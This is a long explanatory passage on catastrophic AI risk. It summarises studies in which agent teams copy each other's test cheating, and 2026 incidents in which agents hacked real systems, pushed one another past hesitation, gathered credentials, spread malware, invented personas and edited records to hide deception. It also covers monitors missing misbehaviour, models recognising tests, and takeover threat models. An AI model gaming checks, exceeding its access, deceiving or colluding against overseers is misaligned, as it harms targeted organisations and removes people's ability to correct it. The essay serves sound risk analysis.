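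Vaid's own study, published in November 2026, is about groups of AI agents. It comprises 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. Vaid fixed the design and main measurements of each experiment in advance. The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions were not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer the test required.

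Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of what each teammate had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

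Catching cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. When the record showed one cheat without saying whether the system had accepted it, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 with one warning in the team chat and to 2 with two warnings. But after the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

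Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when these agents moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated. In a different experiment, Vaid gave each agent a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. On that problem, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had seen a teammate get away with cheating on the first problem, and 32% among those that had started with an empty record. Most of that difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. The bad example seems to have influenced agents mainly while they could still see it, without leaving a lasting change.

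Google DeepMind saw something similar without planting a cheating agent. The technology site tbreak reports that Davide Paglieri and colleagues set 100 agents to work on 71 unproved mathematical statements. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and within 27 minutes fake solutions had spread to all the remaining problems through a shared library. Other agents checked the fakes, warned their peers and filed complaints without being asked, but Vaid adds that they had no tools to stop the spread. Giving agents a proper way to complain may help. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) found significantly less cheating when agents had a tool for reporting faults and a clear policy against reward hacking.

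### What this suggests about stronger systems

These experiments suggest that understanding a rule isn't enough to make a system follow it. Every agent's instructions included the rule, and many agents that broke it said they did so because the record had accepted an earlier cheat. The experiments also show that testing one copy of a model isn't enough to predict what many copies will do together. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* draws the same conclusion from real incidents.

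None of this shows that the agents sought power, tried to survive or wanted to harm anyone. They were trying to pass a programming test that could not be passed honestly because it was faulty. Vaid used a single OpenAI model in 14 of the 17 experiments and planted the first cheat in most of them. A stronger model might spot the fault and report it. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the set-up.

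Greater ability could raise or lower the risk, because it makes honest solutions easier to find, which removes one reason to cheat, but also makes cheating easier to hide. The experiments are good evidence that current training doesn't reliably produce the aims developers intend, but only weak evidence that it produces aims bad enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Means, opponents and correction

Nate Soares argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that a machine without a body could still affect the physical world through an internet connection, because it could get money anonymously and hire people for physical work, such as making genetic material, without meeting them. Carlsmith finds it harder to describe how a machine could take over if it can't use advanced biology, molecular machines or almost unlimited hacking. They disagree about how far ability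 can make up for a lack of means. If Soares is right, cutting off a machine's access to robots achieves little unless somebody also controls its access to people and money.

Possible opponents include governments, other companies and other AI systems. None of them could stop a machine or owner with a decisive strategic advantage. Even when no one has that advantage, Carlsmith worries that a developer who skips precautions, which cost money or make systems less useful, may pull ahead of those who could have stopped its machine. Copies of the same model may also be unreliable opponents for each other, since whatever makes one misbehave may make the others misbehave too.

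People can correct a fault only if they notice it and are still able to act. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) gives as one precondition that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in real use. Such a system could behave well only during tests. Carlsmith adds that a machine with long-term aims might keep behaving well long after its release, until the chance of success was worth the risk of detection.

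Requiring human approval may not help much if people can't judge what they are approving. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, compares the problem to judges deciding on bail after a computer has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, people will find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI that argues its even more capable successor is safe. Companies also hope to have AI do the safety research, but Conitzer notes that people would have to align that AI themselves, and it would be the last system they align. If they got it wrong, they would be relying on a misaligned system to find the mistake.

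In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions for safely letting AI improve itself. Its members filled a spreadsheet with proposals, from fixing computer security weaknesses to ensuring that the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the proposals differed so much because the members were imagining different outcomes. Better computer security would help against an AI that acts only through existing networks, but much less against one that runs its own robot factories.

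### Carlsmith's calculation

In a report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, Carlsmith estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070. He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
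| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it won't seek power in unintended ways than to build AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

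The first premise corresponds roughly to condition 1, the third and fourth to condition 2, and the fifth to the other three. Carlsmith gave the third only 40%, partly because ordinary testing should reveal many problems and because training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot. He gave the fifth 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far short of humans losing control. The estimate leaves out catastrophes in which an obedient machine serves a harmful owner.

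In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The first two premises have become much more likely since he wrote, because companies now compete to sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. If both were certain, multiplying his other four estimates would give about 10%.

Soares thinks even this is far too low. Using a three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix, he gives the premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He accuses Carlsmith of the "multi-stage fallacy", in which people hesitate to give very high probabilities, so each extra stage lowers the product. Someone who cautiously gives each of six stages 80% ends up with 26%, even if they would have called the conclusion likely if asked directly. The same caution raises the estimated risk if survival is the outcome that needs several things to go right. If it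 needs three, each with a 50% chance, the probability of survival is only 12.5%.

People can also forget that the stages may have a common cause. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI, and that each of two failures has a 10% chance in a careful world and a 90% chance in a careless one. Each failure then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying gives 25% for both. The correct figure is 41%, because a first failure is strong evidence that the world is careless. Carlsmith's probabilities are supposed to allow for this, since each assumes the earlier premises are true, but he admits that it is hard to imagine properly what one would believe if they were.

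The criticism identifies a real bias, but that bias can't explain most of the gap between 5% and 77%. Carlsmith's own numbers for the three-premise version are 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%, though his earlier answer may have influenced him. He also replies that some events do require several things to happen, and that humanity might survive without everything on a pessimist's list going right. Rearranging the premises won't settle the two men's main disagreement, which is about how hard it is to give AI safe aims and whether people would recover from a failure.

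The result deserves little weight as a forecast, because it ranged from about 1% to 40% when Carlsmith put in low and high values for the premises. The calculation is more useful for finding out which condition two people disagree about.

### Taking away one condition

Removing any one condition blocks this route to catastrophe, but other kinds of harm may remain, and the condition may come back.

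| What people secure | Harm that could remain | How the danger could return |
|---|---|---|
| The machine lacks the necessary abilities | Failed attempts and local damage | An upgrade, or many more copies |
| The machine and its owner have good aims | Accidents and honest mistakes | Theft, a new owner, further training or bad examples from other agents |
| The machine can't act on the world | Bad or manipulative advice | Somebody follows the advice or connects the machine to a network |
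| An opponent can stop it | A costly conflict | The opponent falls behind or starts using the same machine |
| People can correct errors | Damage done before they notice | They stop understanding what they approve |

Developers can build some of these protections into a machine's design, but a condition shouldn't count as missing if one employee could, in an afternoon, switch off the protection that prevents it. Failing to ask who could restore each condition, and how long that would take, is a sign of a careless assessment.

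The hypothetical company's million AI researchers only partly meet the first condition, because outside AI research they are about as good as ordinary professionals. But a million competent programmers could do a lot of hacking, and they could also build successors with the abilities they lack. The copies' aims are uncertain, and testing single copies wouldn't resolve that, because the copies share code and results, which is how cheating spread in Vaid's teams.

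The other three conditions depend largely on the company. If it keeps the copies off outside networks, has people who understand their work review it, and can shut down its chips, the machine as described probably couldn't cause a catastrophe through its own aims. If the company lets the copies use the internet freely and train their successors without review, the machine gains the means to cause one, and the company loses its best chance of correcting a mistake. Only outside opponents would then be left to stop the machine, and they might be months behind. None of these precautions would help if the company's own aims were harmful.

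## Finding the lowest level at which catastrophe becomes possible

Someone with authority over a nuclear arsenal would need only ordinary human intelligence to start a third world war. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) uses this example to question the usual argument that an AI would first become superintelligent and then take over the world. Superintelligence matters to that argument only because it would include whatever abilities a takeover requires. A machine that had those abilities but was mediocre at everything else would be just as worrying.

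### Crucial capabilities and smaller advantages

Sotala calls these abilities "crucial capabilities" and concentrates on three that could do enormous damage: social manipulation, hacking and biological warfare. How good a machine has to be at any of them to do such damage depends on the defences it meets. A pathogen that would kill millions of people today might do little harm in a world with better masks, vaccines and monitoring. There is therefore no single level at which every machine becomes dangerous, and anyone who calls a system safe without saying which defences they assume has probably overlooked this.

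Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough to let its holder override all opposition. Sotala adds a lower threshold, the major strategic advantage, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He counts a risk as catastrophic if it could seriously damage human well-being around the world and cause at least ten million deaths. A machine that destroyed much of civilisation and itself in the same attack would cause a catastrophe without ever having had a decisive advantage.

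Sotala argues that competition could lead a machine to attack before it was sure of winning. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of taking over now and would have a 60% chance in a year, but there is a 90% chance that a rival machine acts first and ruins its plans. Waiting then gives it only a 6% chance, so it does better to attack now. That attack would fail nine times out of ten, perhaps after killing millions. A machine might also want only to get away from its developers, which requires much less power than ruling the world. This reasoning applies to machines that plan for the long term, and experiments haven't established that current systems do.

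Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019) treats an intelligence explosion as only one route to either kind of advantage. Companies and governments could also hand over one function after another to AI because it does the work more cheaply, until they can't manage without it.

### Turchin and Denkenberger's classification

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger sort several dozen possible catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and by who or what causes the harm. They count only human extinction or the end of civilisation as a catastrophe, a much higher threshold than Sotala's ten million deaths.

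| Level of AI | What it can do | Example of a catastrophe | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | May be superhuman in one field, but can't improve itself | Terrorists use AI to develop pathogens | People who intend harm |
| Narrow, controlling robots | Acts in the physical world with limited understanding | A robotic army receives a wrong command | Human error |
| Young | Somewhat better than most people, and improving itself | AI causes a disaster so that its owners will release it | The AI's own aims |
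| Mature | Has taken control of the Earth | AI told to maximise happiness fills the universe with smiley faces | Badly specified aims |

The last column shows where to direct precautions. Terrorists and misaligned machines require different ones, so better training of AI can't replace laws against terrorism, or vice versa. Turchin and Denkenberger add that methods for controlling superintelligence probably wouldn't work for narrow AI, because narrow AI depends mainly on the people who use it.

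They expect the danger to peak between the first self-improving AI and the moment when one or more AI systems gain global power. A young AI is under time pressure, since its owners could switch it off and rivals could overtake it. They assume that about 100 teams will succeed at evenly spaced times within two years, or about one every seven days. They doubt that a week would be enough for a decisive lead, so several systems might take off at once. But if only five companies had enough chips, the gap would be almost five months.

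The AI systems of 2026 don't fit the scheme neatly. They already help develop their successors, which is supposed to begin with young AI, but good human researchers still outperform them.

### Help with weapons

At the lowest level, AI helps people who want to make weapons. Biological weapons are the main worry, because a small group could start a pandemic. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the Black Death killed between a third and half of Europe's population, and that an engineered pathogen could be worse. They expect rapid technological progress to reduce the expertise and resources needed to make one.

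At this level the machine has no laboratory and no motive, so a person has to supply both. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including hacking, surveillance and biological misuse. These cases are evidence that people look for this kind of help, but not that the help would have been enough to produce a working weapon. A company also can't see how people use models they run on their own computers.

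Developers can't easily leave out the dangerous skills. Lermen (2026) notes in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that dangerous skills are often close to skills people want. For example, Anthropic's Mythos model is good at both attacking and defending computer systems.

### Superhuman skill at hacking

Power stations, transport and food production increasingly depend on computers. Turchin and Denkenberger think that a computer virus with narrow AI would probably not cause extinction if it affected only one kind of system. Many such viruses at once, or one that could infect almost every computer, might cause extinction if designed for maximum damage. A less destructive attack would be enough to kill ten million people.

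Even narrow AI could give a decisive advantage to an owner who was already strong. Turchin and Denkenberger give the example of a nuclear superpower's secret service, which has an army and plenty of money behind it and might need only better strategy or better intelligence.

A hacking system on its own still has no way into machines that aren't connected to anything, and defenders can use AI too. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence might keep pace with each other in largely digital fields, although slow organisational procedures could delay the defenders.

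The evidence is stronger for cyberattacks than for weapons. The journalist Smith (2025) reported that Anthropic had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. In 2026, AI agents attacked real systems that nobody had meant them to attack.

### The incidents of 2026

These incidents happened while developers and evaluators were testing how well models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in at Hugging Face mainly to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a predecessor of GPT-6 Astra. The agents gained extensive access to Hugging Face's systems and full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

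The agents were looking for answers to a test. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and 93% of the problems the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed but expected the grading program to check how they had got them. The program didn't check this, so days of further hacking gained them nothing.

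OpenAI found four patterns behind this behaviour. The agents cheated, kept going when a task seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. When one agent paused because it recognised that an attack was unauthorised, another set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. Some agents stopped working on their own problems and began collecting login details and access for the group. This resembles the pursuit of generally useful resources that Omohundro predicted, although the group had formed to pass a test.

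*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an inquiry for which two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the findings, reports that the agents had a cheat for every problem within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept it.

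Anthropic found four incidents of its own, involving four models. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the real internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library of code, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

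In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It revised this view in September, after researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real and found that the model usually carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned task.

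A later incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did involve deception. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which AISI deliberately gave seven models internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI can't yet say how far the agent understood that the people were real.

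None of these models was superintelligent, so AI can break into real companies at a much lower level. The incidents are weaker evidence about catastrophe, because the damage was small, the agents were trying to finish exercises, and better isolation would have prevented much of it. But people were slow to notice. An OpenAI agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, and the company didn't connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July. Anthropic didn't find a January incident until August. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour, most of which caused no known harm.

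### How many copies a developer could run

The agents in the Hugging Face incident were more effective together than any of them would have been alone. Some looked for weaknesses, some searched for login details, and some coordinated the work. Axios reported that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages. They also interfered with each other's work, and some ignored requests to pause.

Only about 1,200 agents took part, far fewer than a large developer could run. Chan and colleagues estimate the possible workforce from tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model generates. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In a test of AI research tasks, models generated an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives

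10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷,

or 20 million researchers. Because a day's research might take ten times as many tokens or a tenth as many, the range is wide:

| Tokens for one researcher's day of work | Size of the workforce |
|---|---|
| 5,000,000 | 2 million |
| 500,000 | 20 million |
| 50,000 | 200 million |

The estimate assumes today's running costs, so the workforce would be smaller if expert-level systems had to think for much longer about each problem. It also uses all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, leaving none for customers. But Chan and colleagues expect efficiency gains at the current pace to multiply an automated workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

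A workforce of this size could attack thousands of organisations at once, or search for weaknesses in every widely used program. It would still have to wait for physical experiments, and it would need an enormous number of chips. Those chips are in data centres that the owner can switch off, if the owner notices the problem and wants to stop it.

### Researchers that shape their successors

Lermen argues that AI systems that design their successors could cause a failure nobody can undo. A developer who finds a fault today can return to an earlier model, retrain the new one or pause. A misaligned successor far more capable than people might prevent all three.

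Lermen expects people to miss the fault mainly because they would have too much to read. If 10,000 agents each generate 1,000 tokens a second, they produce almost 10¹² tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time can read about 10⁸ words a day, or roughly one word in every 10,000. If computing power grew faster than staff, that fraction would shrink every year.

People can check samples instead of reading everything, and use other AI systems to flag what looks suspicious. This works only if those systems are reliable. Anthropic tested new monitors on the records of its incidents. One kind, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it classified the targets as simulated based on that reasoning. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour.

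Testing the successor may not reveal the fault either. Lermen reports that in tests of Mythos, researchers found internal signs that the model recognised it was being tested in 29% of transcripts, but the model mentioned this in only about 1%. Lermen also expects automation to speed up capability research more than alignment research, because a program's speed is easier to score than its honesty.

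Automated researchers still lack control over which successor the company trains and uses. They gain that control if people approve their proposals without understanding them. No AI system is known to have deliberately given its successor harmful aims, so the argument for this danger is mostly theoretical.

A catastrophe could happen below the level of general superintelligence. The lowest level that could cause ten million deaths is probably reached by a system that helps a malicious group make a weapon, or by one that is superhuman at hacking. Permanent loss of human control most plausibly begins with automated researchers whose work people can no longer check. A general superintelligence could have all of the crucial capabilities at once, and would depend much less on careless owners or weak defences to cause a catastrophe.

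### When the machine obeys

People could also lose control of their future to other people. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this protection would disappear if AI systems loyal to the ruler did the same jobs. Insiders could take over an automated army by secretly making it loyal to them, and a leading company might build its own.

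A usurper could seize power by replacing officials and soldiers with AI that falls short of superintelligence. An AI official only has to do the job about as well as the person it replaces. Making AI more obedient reduces the danger from its own aims, but it makes a takeover by a usurper more dangerous unless the AI also refuses unlawful orders. The main obstacle today is that there are too few capable robots and drones to replace an army. Office work can be automated sooner, and Chan and colleagues warn that each state function AI takes over reduces the number of people whose cooperation a usurper needs.

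A company could also become too powerful more gradually. In one of Sotala's scenarios, Google follows an AI strategist's advice because the advice keeps proving right. The company grows stronger and its behaviour more questionable, until nobody can stop the company. The AI never escapes and has no official authority, but by then it would be hard to say whether the company or the AI was in charge.

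Competition might prevent this. Chan and colleagues note that the spread of AI to other companies and states could help preserve checks on power. But it would also give more people access to the same hacking skills. OpenAI expects that other developers' models, including ones anyone can download, will soon match those in the Hugging Face incident.

### Dangers that arrive before superintelligence can help

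One reply is that people should concentrate on building an aligned superintelligence and let it solve the other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. For example, if AI is about to transform drug discovery, there is little point in spending much more on searching for drugs by hand.

They reject it for dangers that arise before superintelligence. Seizing power should be easier for people who already have some and use AI to gain more than for an AI system acting alone, so a human takeover could happen at an earlier stage. If it succeeded, those people would control the superintelligence that arrived later, and nobody else could use it to restore the balance.

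Some solutions also take years, however good the advice is. Governments have to negotiate treaties and set up institutions, and leaders have to learn enough to use what AI tells them. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if history had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that the negotiators would probably have taken a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

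Other solutions are available only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of reaching superintelligence first and gaining control of everything. It should prefer a guaranteed 20% share, because the first part of such enormous wealth is worth far more to it than the last. Its rival may also accept a deal to avoid the risk of ending up with nothing. Once one country has won, it no longer has a reason to share.

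### Whether narrow skill leaves time to adapt

The main opposing view, which Chan and colleagues allow for, is that superhuman skill in narrow fields may come long before general superintelligence. Society could then deal with one danger at a time and learn from failures while they were still small. Chan and colleagues add that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, since people would still have to run experiments, build supply chains and follow regulations.

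Events so far give this view some support. AI solves famous mathematical problems but can't yet match Epoch AI's staff at their own work. The incidents of 2026 did little damage, and OpenAI and AISI responded by tightening controls on internet access and improving monitoring.

How much time this leaves depends on which skills AI gains early. Superhuman mathematics is fairly harmless, but a first serious failure in biology could kill millions of people. AI research is also a narrow skill, and a machine that became superhuman at it might develop the others within months. The argument that there is plenty of time is therefore strongest if AI research is hard to automate, or if automating it doesn't lead to an intelligence explosion.

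It is also hard to tell whether people are adapting successfully. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise they are being tested. If they merely recognise the tests, the improvement may not carry over to real use.

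The hypothetical company's million AI researchers are below the low end of Chan and colleagues' range, so a large developer could run that many. The copies could do a lot of damage online without causing close to ten million deaths, so the greater danger is in what they build. If each copy writes 500,000 tokens a day, together they write 500 billion, and the company would need more than five million full-time readers to keep up. If the company lets them train a successor that nobody has properly checked, it has reached the level at which a permanent catastrophe is possible, even though none of the copies is smarter than the best human researcher.

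## Working out what changes at full superintelligence

If AI could cause a catastrophe without being superintelligent, it isn't obvious how much danger superintelligence adds. People who think it adds a lot make four claims. People could no longer check the system's work directly. Good behaviour in weaker systems might not carry over to superintelligent ones. One system, or an alliance of them, might be able to overpower everyone else. And if something went wrong, people might not get a second attempt.

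MIRI uses "superintelligence" for AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones, which makes it powerful by definition. The definition used here covers only cognitive skill, so it leaves open whether a superintelligence, which might still be running on one sealed computer, could overpower anyone.

### Work that people can't check

Below superintelligence, people lose track of AI research mainly because there is too much of it to read. A superintelligence might also produce work that nobody could understand however long they studied it. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* compares this to asking a dog whether its owner should move to Japan or Turkey. The owner may sincerely want to know, but the dog can't understand the options, and even after the move it understands little of what happened. Conitzer argues that a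 superintelligence would be hard to instruct sensibly, whether or not it wanted to obey. Some people think humans could understand anything, given enough time. If they are right, speed would be the only obstacle to checking a superintelligence's work, and slowing it down would help.

People would probably find it hard to judge a superintelligence's design for its successor, and they might discover a mistake too late. Checking work is often easier than doing it. For example, a short computer program can check every step of a proof that no mathematician could have found. But judging the design would probably be more like watching a chess grandmaster give up a queen, when a beginner can't tell whether the move is brilliant or a blunder until later in the game.

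Researchers therefore look for ways to let a weaker judge, a person or an AI system they already trust, oversee a stronger system. Lermen describes one method from Google DeepMind's safety plans that uses layers of monitors. Monitors that need little compute pass uncertain cases to more capable ones, so people have to read only a few. The method fails if a low-compute monitor is confident but wrong, or if the most capable monitor is misaligned.

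Lermen cites several experiments suggesting that AI systems get harder to judge as they improve. Needham and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could tell records of AI tests from records of real use. Given one record of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would correctly pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that awareness of being tested grows predictably with a model's size. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of this awareness in its Mythos model, misbehaviour rose modestly, which suggests that ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was. A larger model's written reasoning also tends to reflect less faithfully how it reached its answer, so a judge learns less from reading it.

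In these experiments, people could still work out whether the model had behaved well, but they might be unable to do so for a superintelligence's most advanced work. Anthropic has had AI agents research how to train a strong model under a weak supervisor, but someone will still have to decide whether their solutions would work on a model stronger than any that exists. People may also become worse judges over time. Lermen points out that they tend to stop double-checking an automated process once the first few results prove correct.

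### The gap between before and after

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the central difficulty is the lack of a second attempt. They explain this further in an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*. Before a certain point, AI can't kill everyone or resist attempts to change its goals. After that point, it "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed".

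Any test that people could survive failing has to take place before an AI can overpower them. But a system that knows it can't win has a reason to behave well whatever its aims, and that reason disappears once it can win. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such testing to making a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would be a good dictator of the country. The townspeople can beat Bob up, so his good behaviour shows little about what he would do with an army.

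Researchers could try to trick a weaker AI into believing that it could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this would test only a system that can be fooled, and only with fake weapons. Researchers could also study a system's internal workings to predict what it would do with a real opportunity. That prediction would depend on a theory of how AI minds change as they become superintelligent, and nobody could test the theory beforehand.

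Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, uses space probes to illustrate the problem. NASA built the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio so engineers could fix faults after it reached Mars. In 1982, an update meant to help the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, so nobody could correct the mistake. In 1993, NASA lost the Mars Observer, probably because fuel vapour had leaked and built up over 11 months in zero gravity. Ground tests couldn't fully reproduce those conditions, and NASA lost the probe even though its engineers understood the physics far better than anyone understands the inside of an AI model.

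Yudkowsky claims that people won't learn enough from weaker systems, not that they can learn nothing from them. His critics mostly accept that some attempt will be the first one that matters, but disagree with him about how much earlier lessons will help. In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, one commenter quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects to learn a lot from trial and error, and Sam Marks, who suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are any good at it. Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, adds that people sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as they did with the moon landing, by first practising in less dangerous but similar enough conditions.

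Having only one attempt doesn't make failure likely. Yudkowsky's other main example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that failed to save France in 1940. As a commenter on his post points out, Germany also had only one attempt, and its plan worked. The strength of Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends on how badly people understand AI and how different the final conditions would be. The gap alone is a good reason for caution, because it means nobody can finish testing a superintelligence safely, but it doesn't establish that everyone would die. One critic, Collier, agrees in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high, but rejects the claim that everyone would certainly die.

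### Whether gradual progress closes the gap

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, objects in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* that Yudkowsky and Soares treat a gradual process as having two stages. He expects a long series of models, each a little more capable and given more responsible work. An AI called Bob, for example, would be an intern, then a manager, then the mayor of a real town. For the final step to be a surprise, every earlier version of Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak thinks it much more likely that misaligned systems would cause a series of growing accidents, so people would fail only after missing many chances to respond.

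Yudkowsky and Soares's defenders answer that, however small the steps, there is still a point after which a failure kills people before they can learn from it. One commenter on Barak's post imagines an AI whose chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and which will try once it believes the chance is 23%. It behaves well for 22 days, and then the first attempt people see is a serious one. If its developers can trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, it tries on day 18 instead, when they have an 82% chance of surviving and learning something. The commenter isn't sure what they could do with the lesson.

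Another commenter supposes that AI systems above some level of skill can reliably hide their aims, but that only much more capable ones can take over. Researchers could then study only the systems that hide their aims badly, and would have to hope that their methods also worked on those that hide them well. In the same discussion, someone who co-wrote OpenAI's research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, warns that observed misbehaviour may fall to zero as models get better at recognising tests, which would look like progress.

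The incidents of 2026 support Barak in one respect, because the models caused visible trouble long before they could have caused a catastrophe. But Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models have improved or have only learned to recognise tests, which is the confusion Barak's critics predicted. Barak grants that present alignment methods won't be enough for much stronger systems and that people might explain the warnings away.

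Gradual progress also means people have to succeed repeatedly. If each new generation of superintelligence had an independent 95% chance of being safe, the chance that ten generations would all be safe would be only about 60%. Those odds improve if people learn from each success, or if a safe superintelligence helps make the next one safe.

### Rival systems and help from weaker AI

A superintelligence couldn't overpower everyone if others of similar strength opposed it. Barak notes that there would be many copies from several companies, and some of those trying to escape would probably get caught. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that setting up superintelligences to police each other is another scheme that people can't fully test in advance. Yudkowsky adds that superintelligences could agree to divide resources in a way that left none of them worse off than fighting would. If none of them cared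 about people, they would have no reason to leave people a share.

That reply assumes that every superintelligence is misaligned. If even one cared about people and was strong enough to be worth bargaining with, the others would have to offer it something it wanted. Rivalry therefore helps most if developers make different mistakes, and much less if they all use the same methods. The AI agents that cooperated to break into Hugging Face show that separate copies of a model don't automatically keep each other in check.

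The other hope is that somewhat weaker AI could help to align superintelligence. Will MacAskill, in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, asks how anyone can be confident that this help would not be enough. People could use nearly human-level systems for safety research, gain time by restricting what those systems can do, and even make deals with misaligned ones. According to Barak, Yudkowsky and Soares think any AI will be either too weak to help much or too capable to trust. There may well be useful systems in between, because people don't need to trust a model's motives when it finds a flaw in a safety method, as long as they can check the flaw themselves. Using such a system to show that no flaws remain is much harder.

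### Where the arguments depend on speed

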